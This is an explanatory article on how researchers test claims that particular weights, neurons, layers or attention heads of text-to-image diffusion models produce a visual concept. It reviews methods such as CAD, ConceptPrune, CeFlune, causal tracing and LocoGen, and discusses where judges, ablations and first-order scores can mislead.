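# Evaluating claims about which parts of a text-to-image model produce a visual concept

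## What is being claimed, and the steps of a test

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or a chain of several, that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody has a record of which ones do what. Researchers try to work this out afterwards, and they usually report their results in the form "this part of the model produces that concept". A concept is anything visible that an image can show or lack, such as an object, a style, a person or an attribute like "wet". These claims have practical as well as scientific uses, because someone who knew which weights produce nudity, or a living artist's style, could switch those off and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

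In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) estimated how much individual weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, contribute to images of a church. They set the top 0.1% of weights to zero, generated 500 images, and classified them with ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. ResNet-50 labelled 76.2% of the unmodified model's images as churches, but only 1.6% of the modified model's. Its accuracy on nine other classes of object, including chain saws and parachutes, fell less, from 78.4% to 73.5%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the model's knowledge of a concept is located in a small number of weights.

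A "small" share of the weights can still be a large number of them. According to a copy of the developers' notes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the main network of Stable Diffusion v1 has 860 million weights, and 0.1% of that is 860,000. Nguyen and colleagues cut weights in only some of its layers, so they cut fewer than that, but probably still tens or hundreds of thousands.

### From prompt to picture

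Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which runs three networks in turn. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Guided by those vectors, a denoiser produces a compressed image, called the latent, and a decoder expands it into pixels. In Stable Diffusion v1, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel image is a 64 by 64 grid, eight times smaller along each side. Working on the smaller grid saves a lot of computation but loses some fine texture and small lettering. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, describe a revival of models that skip the compression to avoid this loss. They still consider diffusion, the method the denoiser uses, the dominant way to generate images.

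Diffusion works by learning to undo noise. During training, the developers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly one towards zero, and $x_t$ goes from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The denoiser receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption, and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats this some 20 to 50 times. Many newer models are trained with a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise, but they still generate pictures through repeated passes.

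Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system uses

$$\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

with a guidance scale $s$ well above one. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for instance, reports results at 50 steps and a scale of 7.5. Anyone who alters the denoiser should keep this in mind, since the system multiplies whatever change the intervention makes to the difference in the brackets.

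The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and a single integer, the seed, determines its output. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should give the same picture, while a different seed gives a different one. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes a classifier that identifies which seed produced an image with over 99.9% accuracy. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects in various settings, generating 480 images for each of five seeds. The share of correct images ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% depending on the seed alone. Someone who compared one seed before an intervention with another seed after it could therefore report an effect of about 12 percentage points even if the intervention did nothing.

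The same weights run at every step, but their effect on the image can change from step to step. *DifFRACT* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the text matters mostly in the early steps, and that Stable Diffusion settles the composition first and the style in the middle steps. A part may therefore be important for a concept at step 5 but have no effect on it at step 40.

### How the words reach the image

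The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at successively coarser resolutions and then works back up to the full grid. Text enters through cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer computes a query vector, a row of $Q$, for each position in the latent. It also computes a key and a value, rows of $K$ and $V$, for each token of the prompt. Multiplying a query by every key gives one score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. If "church" has a weight of 0.7 at some position, most of the text information arriving there comes from that token. Separate self-attention layers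 use the same formula to pass information between positions of the image.

Current generators have mostly replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a uniform stack of blocks that treats small patches of the latent as tokens. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image as examples. Most leading models follow a variant called MM-DiT, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. MM-DiT puts text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them, but uses separate weights for each kind of token. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), Flux combines such blocks with others in which text and image tokens share weights.

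Joint attention changes what a researcher can remove from the model. In a U-Net, the text enters through separate cross-attention layers. In an MM-DiT, image patches attend to words and to each other in the same softmax, and the text vectors change from block to block because they also attend to the image. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, handle this by scoring every attention head twice, once for what it passes on from text tokens and once for what it passes on from image tokens.

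### What can count as a component

A component is any part of the generator that a researcher can change on its own. The smallest is a single weight. A neuron is one output of a layer, together with the weights that feed it. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, and a block is a group of layers that repeats through the network. Components also include learned features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity identified by a second, smaller network. A single feature may involve thousands of neurons and need not match any of the units above.

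Current work uses all of these sizes. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reviews methods that prune individual weights in feed-forward layers (which process each position separately), methods that silence neurons in cross-attention, and methods that retrain selected modules of the text encoder or whole transformer blocks. Some methods select denoising steps, which are times to intervene rather than parts of the model. The choice of size limits what a test can find. Testing only whole blocks cannot reveal that a concept depends on a thousand weights in one of them, and testing only the denoiser will miss anything the text encoder contributes.

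### The five steps

Nearly every test of such a claim follows the same order, whether the generator is an old U-Net or a new transformer.

1. **Fix the concept and the prompts.** Nguyen and colleagues took ten classes of object. Yamamoto and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. It is wise to rank components on one set of prompts and test on another, as *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) does, because a ranking can fit the quirks of particular wordings.

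2. **Rank the components.** Each component gets an attribution, a number for how much it contributes to the concept. Both teams estimated it from gradients, which measure how a small change in a component would shift some chosen output. Yamamoto and colleagues ranked 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

3. **Intervene on the top of the ranking.** Ablation removes a component's effect, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Swapping replaces a component's output in one generation with its output in another, so that the "red door" run receives some of the signals from the "blue door" run. The generator after the intervention is the altered model.

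4. **Generate images from the same prompts and seeds**, with the same number of steps and the same guidance scale, using the unmodified and the altered model.

5. **Let a judge score the images.** The judge is an external model that decides whether an image shows the concept. ResNet-50 played this part for the churches. Yamamoto and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and answers in text. The share of images that the judge accepts is the measured concept rate.

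Yamamoto and colleagues counted a swap as a success when the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported the swapped-in attribute. Averaged over five attributes, swapping the four top-ranked components succeeded in 56% of cases, and swapping the top 32 succeeded in 86%. Swapping the same numbers of randomly chosen components succeeded in only 7.5% and 12.5% of cases. The ranking therefore carries information about which components matter, to the extent that the judge's reports can be trusted.

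### One fall, three causes

Suppose a researcher generates 100 images of a church with the unmodified model, and the judge accepts 80. People check this first batch carefully and agree with the judge on every image. The researcher then sets some of the model's weights to zero and generates 100 more images from the same seeds, and the judge accepts 20. The invented figures below show three situations in which the judge would accept 20 images from the second batch.

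| After the intervention | Judge finds a church | People find a church | The images the judge rejects | Castle prompts: people find a castle (90 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights produced churches | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | Sound pictures of streets and fields | 88 of 100 |
| The cut damaged the model | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | Smears and noise | 25 of 100 |
| The judge is wrong | 20 of 100 | 78 of 100 | Mostly churches, in a flat, odd style | 88 of 100 |

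The measured rate falls by 60 points in all three cases. In the last row, the true rate, as people would count it, has hardly changed, but the judge accepts only about a quarter of the images that do show a church. A real experiment can mix all three, with some churches gone, some images ruined and some churches missed by the judge.

Damage is the easiest of these to check for. In the church experiment, the 1.6% comes from zeroing weights in feed-forward layers. When Nguyen and colleagues cut top-ranked weights in the residual connections instead, the church rate fell to 3.8%, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.4% to 10.2%. The two interventions look nearly equal on the church figures alone, but they differ in specificity, which is how far the target changes while other concepts and image quality stay the same. Random cuts can do similar harm. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive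 Models* (2026), which studies non-diffusion generators, reports that intervening on a random 5% of positions reduced the target concept only slightly and badly degraded the rest of the image.

Whether the weights are responsible is harder to settle, even when the model no longer draws churches and everything else is intact. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an intervention that makes the concept itself less likely from one that disrupts how the prompt guides the image. In the second case, the weights help connect the word to the picture, and the ability to draw a church may survive elsewhere in the model. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests for this by lightly retraining the altered model and checking whether the concept returns.

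The church weights look incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues ran two attacks on their altered model, using prompts that an algorithm had optimised to bring the church back, and these succeeded 40% and 48% of the time. They take this as support for localisation, since most rival methods did no better. But these success rates also suggest that much of what the model needs to draw a church remained. Altering Stable Diffusion 2.1 by the same procedure reduced the church rate only from 90.6% to 38.0%, whereas the other nine classes all ended below 7%.

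The judge can be unreliable even before any intervention. ResNet-50 accepted just 7.2% of the unmodified model's cassette players. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of Stable Diffusion, and it may be one. But the usual version of ResNet-50 must pick one of 1,000 labels, some of which are close neighbours, such as "tape player" for cassette players and "monastery" for churches. A decent picture that gets the neighbouring label counts as a failure. When the team zeroed weights that seemed to suppress the concept, the cassette-player rate rose to 27.6%, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the model produced more cassette players or ones that fit the classifier's category better. A newer judge can have the same problem, and Yamamoto and colleagues state that they did not check theirs against human ratings.

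## Finding responsible weights and neurons

Researchers can't test hundreds of millions of weights one at a time, so they score them all at once and intervene only on the highest-scoring ones. Some scores measure how active a component is when the concept appears. Others estimate how much of the concept would disappear if the component were removed. Either kind of score needs to be confirmed by an intervention, because a very active component can have no effect on the concept, and an estimated effect can be far from the real one.

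### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for this work in *GAN Dissection*. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns random numbers into an image in one pass, without a prompt. Each GAN generated one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. The components they studied were units. A unit is one channel of a layer, a coarse grid of activations that covers the whole image.

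To find out which object a unit goes with, they enlarged its grid to the size of the image and kept the positions where the activation passed a threshold. They compared these with the output of a segmentation network, which names the object at each pixel. The score is the overlap, or intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is active and the object is present}}{\text{pixels where the unit is active or the object is present}}$$

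In a model that generates images of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle.

Overlap is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also forced units off (to zero) and on (to a fixed value typical of the object). The average causal effect is the amount of the object that the segmentation network detects with the units on, minus the amount it detects with them off. Objects tended to depend on several units, and there are too many sets of 20 units out of 512 to try them all, so they gave each unit a setting from 0 to 1 and adjusted all the settings together by gradient descent to maximize the causal effect. A penalty on large settings kept the number of important units small.

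Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates images of conference rooms. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs shrank and rarely disappeared. They suspect the GAN had learned that a conference room must include chairs. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. So if an object survives ablation, the researcher may have picked the wrong units, or the generator may be unable to produce the scene without that object.

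Two of their checks are worth copying. In the first, they switched off 20 units that caused visible flaws, and people judged the altered image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were switched off. In the second, they compared the segmentation network's labels with people's. This check matters because the network was used both to pick the units and to measure the effect. People agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. The network had a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. But this comparison used images from the unmodified generator, so it doesn't show how accurate the network is on images made with units switched off.

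### Weight times gradient

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, moved the search to single weights, which they call neurons, in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wanted the model to draw one particular subject, such as somebody's cat, from a few photographs. Their loss $L$ measures how badly the denoiser cleans up noisy versions of those photographs, with an extra term that keeps ordinary cats as they were. Shrinking a weight $w$ to $\alpha w$, with $\alpha$ just below one, changes the loss by about

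$$-(1-\alpha)\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Scaling a weight $w$ down slightly lowers the loss $L$ when $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ is positive. The slope at the weight's full value may not predict the effect of larger reductions, so Liu and colleagues add up this product at several scaled-down values of the weight. They call the weight a "concept neuron" if the total passes a threshold. About 1.3% of the attention-layer parameters passed for a single subject.

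The name is misleading, because setting these weights to zero makes the subject *appear*. Zeroing the weights for a cat together with those for a wooden pot produced both in one picture. In practice, Liu and colleagues compute the sum by running gradient descent on a scaling factor for every weight, which is a restricted form of training. The result is a list of deletions that makes the model draw this cat. Surprisingly, deletions alone can do this, but that is poor evidence that the unmodified model stored anything about the cat in those weights, since it had presumably never seen that particular cat.

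### Scoring by activity

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked for weights whose removal makes a concept disappear, and they used no gradients. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", starting from the same seed, and recorded the activations inside its 16 feed-forward layers. In each layer, a second weight matrix $W$ converts the activations $h_j$ into outputs. The weight that connects activation $j$ to output $i$ gets the score

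$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert$$

where the norm $\lVert h_j\rVert$ measures the overall size of that activation across all prompts and image positions. At a given denoising step, the method selects a weight that passes two tests. Its score on the Van Gogh prompts must be in the top few percent of its row, meaning the weights that feed the same output, and it must exceed the same weight's score on the plain prompts. Chavhan and colleagues pooled the selections from the early steps (the first 10 of 50 were enough in most cases) and set those weights to zero. The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices they searched, and by their estimate about 0.12% of the model.

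The weight is the same on both sets of prompts, so the comparison only tests whether its activation is larger for Van Gogh. A weight of 0.5 whose activation has size 10.1 on the Van Gogh prompts and 10.0 on the plain ones scores 5.05 and 5.00, and it passes because any margin is enough. A weight that works against the style can pass as easily as one that helps produce it. The rule is therefore likely to select weights whose activations are large for almost any prompt. When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer, a breed of spaniel, they also removed a few related dog breeds.

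### Scoring by predicted effect

The church experiment used Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD), a method that Nguyen and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. CAD scores a weight by the predicted effect of removing it.

The derivation starts from a function $J(c,w)$, a single number for how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses the concept $c$. Suppose that a researcher sets some of the weights to zero, and let $m_i$ be 0 for a removed weight and 1 for one that stays. CAD assumes that $J$ is roughly linear in these switches:

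$$J \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the attribution of weight $i$. The direct way to find it is to remove random sets of weights many times, measure $J$ each time, and fit a regression. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier team that did this needed 100,000 measurements to examine one prediction of an image classifier, and 200,000 for a language model. That many measurements would take far too long on a diffusion model.

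CAD instead uses the slope of $J$ at the unmodified weights. Removing weight $i$ changes it by $-w_i$, so a first-order (straight-line) expansion predicts that $J$ will fall by $w_i$ times the slope. For a set $S$ of removed weights, with $\tilde w$ for the weights afterwards,

$$J(c,w)-J(c,\tilde w)\approx\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all weights at once. Scoring and editing took about 66 seconds per object, compared with 230 seconds for ConceptPrune. Researchers call the shortcut attribution patching when they apply it to activations instead of weights.

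Three invented weights show how the score behaves.

| Weight $w$ | Gradient $\partial J/\partial w$ | Score | Predicted change in $J$ if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | falls by 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | rises by 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | rises by 0.1 |

The second weight has the steepest gradient, but the first matters more because it is farther from zero. Nguyen and colleagues call weights with a positive score positive components, and expect removing them to weaken the concept. Removing negative components, which have a negative score, should strengthen it. Removing all three weights in the table should lower $J$ by only 0.1 because their effects nearly cancel.

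#### What J measures

Everything depends on the choice of $J$, and CAD uses two. For erasing a concept, $J$ is the average squared distance between the noise that the denoiser predicts with the prompt and the noise it predicts with an empty prompt:

$$J_{\text{erase}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_{\text{empty}}-\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}\rVert^2$$

The average is over noisy versions of images that the model generated for the concept. The guidance scale multiplies the difference inside the bars during generation. If $J$ reached zero, the prompt "church" would have the same effect as no prompt.

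The formula doesn't use the finished image, so a weight that helps connect the word "church" to the picture can score just as high as one that shapes the steeple. A subtler problem is that Nguyen and colleagues treat $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ as a constant when they take the gradient. As a result, a weight that shifts both predictions by the same amount can get a high score, even though removing it leaves the distance between them unchanged. These weights have a general role in the model, so removing them may cause some of the damage to other concepts.

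For strengthening a concept, $J$ is the ordinary training error with a minus sign, measured on a few photographs of the concept:

$$J_{\text{amplify}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}\rVert^2$$

CAD then removes the weights with the lowest scores. In terms of the training error $L=-J$, these weights have the largest $w\,\partial L/\partial w$, which is almost exactly the criterion in *Cones*. So the "concept neurons" of Liu and colleagues correspond to CAD's negative components, not to the weights that CAD removes to erase a concept.

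### How well CAD's scores hold up

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the approximation. In each of 1,000 trials, they removed a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the actual change in $J$ with the sum of the scores. The two correlated well. This supports the expansion for random sets, whose members mostly have middling scores. But CAD removes the most extreme weights in the ranking, for which a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate. The test also measures only $J$, so evidence linking $J$ to the pictures has to come from the image experiments.

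In those, the team zeroed at most 0.1% of the weights in each row of the feed-forward layers, or five weights in a row of 5,000. This cap spreads the cuts across the network, so when Nguyen and colleagues call knowledge "localized", they mean that it depends on few weights, which need not be close together. They ran the church test on all ten object classes, with 500 images for each, and also tried ConceptPrune on the same model. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, with means taken over all ten classes.

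| Erased class | Target: unmodified | Target: CAD | Target: ConceptPrune | Other classes: unmodified | Other classes: CAD | Other classes: ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 21.0 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 65.0 |
| English springer | 93.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
| Mean of ten | 78.2 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 66.0 |

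CAD erased more than ConceptPrune on average and did less harm, but part of that gap may come from the rerun. In their own experiments, Chavhan and colleagues reported a mean of 1.8% on erased classes and 80.4% on the others, with no erased class above 6.9%. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues had to guess one setting missing from the ConceptPrune paper. But the church result does seem to be a real weakness. When *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different prompts, ResNet-50 still found a church in 24% of images.

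The figures for other classes probably understate the side effects. The ten classes are a fish, a dog, a building, and machines and other objects, so erasing the English springer leaves no other dog to test. A loss of related breeds like the one Chavhan and colleagues noticed would not show up here.

Successful erasure is also weaker evidence for the scores than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues compared CAD with UCE, which rewrites parts of cross-attention so that the target word leads to something else, without searching for responsible weights. UCE also brought chain saws down to 0.0%, and it kept the other classes at 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for CAD. Removing a concept by changing certain weights therefore doesn't establish that those weights produced it. Zeroing an equal number of random weights in the same layers would have been a more informative comparison, but the object results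 don't include it.

The same scoring rule worked much worse outside the feed-forward layers. Averaged over the ten classes, cutting top-ranked weights in self-attention left 5.3% on the target class and 58.0% on the others. The figures were 25.4% and 42.3% in cross-attention, and 19.0% and 20.9% in the residual connections. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights in these modules serve many concepts at once. The first-order estimate could also be less accurate there, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

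For styles, the team removed five painters one at a time and used LPIPS, a score for the visual difference between two pictures, to measure how much the images changed. Removing Van Gogh changed Van Gogh images by 0.198 and images in the other styles by 0.089. For Rembrandt, the figures were 0.320 and 0.152. In both cases the target images changed about twice as much as the rest, but LPIPS registers any visible change, including changes unrelated to brushwork. Removing either Rembrandt or Caravaggio could also affect the other, as one would expect if similar styles share weights.

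#### Negative components

To amplify a concept, Nguyen and colleagues used five photographs per class and removed the weights with the lowest scores. The rate for churches rose from 76.2% to 93.8%, while the rate for the other classes fell from 78.4% to 74.4%. The rate for chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.2%, and the rate for cassette players also improved from a very low start. The team takes this as proof that some weights suppress concepts.

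The rates rose, but the reason is less certain. ResNet-50 scored the results, and the photographs were ones it already classified correctly. Removing weights to lower the error on five such photographs is a small amount of training towards them, as in *Cones*. The model may have become better at drawing churches that look like the photographs, even if no weight had suppressed churches before. Testing on photographs chosen by a different classifier, or scoring with a different judge, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

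Nguyen and colleagues also tried multiplying the negative components instead of removing them, which ought to weaken the concept. If $J$ were linear, multiplying them by 1.5 would have half the effect of multiplying them by 2. The mean rate on the target classes was 78.3% at a factor of 1.5, within 0.1 percentage points of the unmodified model, and 3.5% at a factor of 2. At a factor of 3 it was 0.2%, but the rate on the other classes had also dropped, to 35.8%. A smooth change in $J$ could still produce the sudden drop between 1.5 and 2, since a picture may stay recognisable up to some point and then become unrecognisable. Whatever the cause, a weight's score poorly predicts the concept rate at any particular strength of intervention.

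### When the scores miss a responsible part

A first-order score can be zero for a component that the concept depends on. Suppose that two parts of a model, $a$ and $b$, can each draw a church without the other:

$$J = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

Here 1 means that a part works normally and 0 means that it has been removed. At $a=b=1$, the slope of $J$ with respect to $a$ is $1-b=0$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $1-a=0$. Both parts therefore score zero, even though removing both takes $J$ from 1 to 0.

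Actually removing one part at a time wouldn't help, because $J$ stays at 1 as long as the other part remains. The regression that CAD replaces would do better. If each trial removes each part with a probability of one half, both parts get a coefficient of 0.5, because half of the trials that remove one part also remove the other. The coefficient shrinks with the removal probability, to 0.01 at a probability of 1%. Removing many parts at random can therefore expose backups that removing a few misses, but the measurements then come from a badly damaged model.

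Scoring at reduced strength takes less computation. At $a=b=0.5$, each slope is 0.5 and each score is 0.25, so the method detects both parts. The simple version of Liu and colleagues' sum, taken over a range of values between zero and full strength, would also detect this pair. Their adaptive version chooses the next value by taking a step proportional to the current score, so with a score of zero it would never leave the starting point.

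Another remedy is to remove weights in rounds and recompute the scores after each round. Suppose the backup is slightly weaker, with $a=1$ and $b=0.9$. Then $a$ scores 0.1 and $b$ scores 0. After $a$ is removed, $b$ scores 0.9. CAD computes its scores only once, before any removal, so it would rank $b$ among the irrelevant weights. Such backups may be one reason 38% of the church images survived in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

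The opposite error occurs when a concept needs several parts together. If $J=ab$ and both parts equal 1, each part scores 1. Adding the scores predicts that removing both parts will lower $J$ by 2, but it falls by only 1. The sum overstates the group's effect, although the scores still rank the right parts highest.

### A search modelled on brain scans

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* also presents its own search method, CeFlune, which is based on functional magnetic resonance imaging and uses neither gradients nor weight sizes. Neuroscientists scan a person's brain during a task and at rest, and infer that the regions where the signals differ are involved in the task. In CeFlune, the "task" is generating with a prompt such as "parachute", and "rest" is generating with empty text. *Cones* cites the same inspiration, but CeFlune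 follows the procedure much more closely.

The team's "Unit Neurons" are large components, each a complete linear layer with its weight matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 264 of them by the team's count. The selection has four steps.

1. At every denoising step, compute a statistic for the layer's input and for its output, and subtract the first from the second. With the settings that the team used, the statistic is in effect the sum of the absolute activations divided by their overall length, $\sum_n|h_n|/\lVert h\rVert_2$. It is high when activity is spread evenly over many values and low when a few values dominate.
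2. Repeat this over the whole generation, which gives one curve per layer and prompt.
3. Average the curves over 60 seeds, separately for task and rest.
4. Compare the two average curves with a Spearman test, which checks whether they rise and fall in the same order. Select the layer if the correlation is *not* statistically significant, meaning a p-value of 0.05 or more. (If fewer than two layers qualify, the method adds layers with a significant negative correlation.)

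This rule doesn't measure how strongly a layer responds. Doubling every activation leaves the statistic unchanged, so a layer whose curve is much higher under "parachute" but has the same shape counts as unresponsive. The rule also selects layers for lacking a significant correlation, so random noise can get a layer selected. The team's stability test shows how much noise there is. The layers selected with a single seed had an average overlap of only 20% with those selected with 60 seeds (layers in both sets, divided by layers in either). The overlap was 75% with 30 seeds and 83% with 50. All of these seeds came from the same 60, so the overlap had to approach 100% as the number of seeds grew. A fresh set of 60 seeds would have been a stronger test.

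CeFlune selected six layers each for church and parachute. The parachute layers contain 11.2 million parameters, about 1% of the model. The method then retrains the selected layers so that the target prompt no longer steers the image towards the concept. After retraining, the judges found no church in 88% of images and no parachute in 100%. Erasing church did not measurably reduce how well images matched ordinary captions, as scored by CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. Erasing parachute lowered that score from 25.8 to 19.6, a large drop, so the 100% result for parachute partly reflects damage to the model.

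The team also retrained randomly chosen layers, which lets readers estimate what the search contributes. They averaged the results over six concepts, including church, parachute and Van Gogh's style.

| Retrained layers | Images without the detected concept |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 14.2% |
| Random, same number of layers | 67.1% |
| Random, similar number of parameters | 74.5% |
| Selected by CeFlune | 96.8% |

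Retraining the selected layers worked clearly better than retraining random ones, so the search finds something useful. But retraining random layers achieved between 64% and 73% of the improvement. Most of the erasure came from the retraining itself, which can apparently suppress a concept from many places in the network. A layer can therefore be a good place to retrain even if it contributed little to producing the concept.

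Setting the selected layers to zero tests more directly which components the unmodified model uses. This raised the share of images without the concept to 87.5%, but the caption score fell to 21.5, compared with 24.6 after retraining. The team reports no matching test with random layers set to zero, so it is unclear whether the concepts vanished because these particular layers produced them or because the model had lost six layers.

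Components this large are also unlikely to belong to a single concept. The team ran the search for 40 concepts and compared the layers selected for each. Buildings tended to share layers with other buildings, but some pairs from unrelated categories also had an overlap of up to 0.71, equivalent to two sets of six layers with five in common. The team gives this sharing as a reason to retrain the layers instead of zeroing them.

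## Finding responsible layers, blocks and attention heads

A generator with hundreds of millions of weights has only a few dozen layers, so researchers can intervene on each layer in turn and look at the images instead of relying on estimates. A large model can have more than a thousand attention heads, though, so methods for heads go back to scoring all of them first and intervening on the highest-ranked ones.

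### Restoring one layer at a time

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing, a technique from language model research, to Stable Diffusion. Causal tracing involves running the model three times on one caption, such as "a vase in the style of Van Gogh".

1. In the clean run, the model generates the image as usual, and the researcher stores the activations of every layer.
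2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before they enter the rest of the model. The image loses the style.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, the layer counts as causal. Basu and colleagues measured the effect as

$$\text{AIE}=\left|\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}},c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\right|$$

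where CLIPScore is the similarity that CLIP computes between an image $x$ and the caption $c$. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so in practice they compared layers by the first term alone. To set a cut-off, they asked people which restored images matched the caption, using ten prompts per attribute. They then took the lowest average score among the layers that had passed with people.

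They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, using 168 captions for objects and 560 each for styles and colours. They left out viewpoints and counts because the unmodified model often got these wrong, and a restored run can't recover something missing from the clean run's image.

In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore a concept, and these layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, which surprised the team because text enters the U-Net through these layers. In the text encoder, only its first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example).

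Basu and colleagues tested the first layer by rewriting one of its weight matrices so that captions with the concept had the effect of captions without it. The edit took less than a second and removed styles and objects, while the same edit in any later layer changed little. This is good evidence that the first layer is an effective place to edit, but weaker evidence of where the model stores what a Van Gogh looks like. The layer comes right after the point where the noise enters, so restoring it may partly repair the caption before the other layers use it.

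### Giving some layers a different prompt

Only some models have the single location in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, a larger model with two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder. Tracing the U-Nets was not much more useful. About 5% of SDXL's layers restored a concept, and none of DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

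They therefore developed LocoGen, which does the reverse: it starts with a generation that shows the concept and withholds the concept from a few cross-attention layers. Normally, all these layers compute their keys and values from the same text vectors. LocoGen gives most of them the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gives a few the vectors for "a painting". If the style disappears, those few layers were controlling it.

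SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which makes 54,740 possible sets of three. LocoGen tests only the 68 sets of adjacent layers. For a style or an object, it picks the set that most lowers the CLIPScore with the original caption. For a fact, such as who is President of the United States, it picks the set that most raises the score with the replacement caption. If no set passes a threshold, LocoGen tries larger sets.

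In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the intervention and confirmed the change in 92.58% of them. All the pairs came from sets of layers that the search had selected, so the figure doesn't measure how often other sets would have had the same effect.

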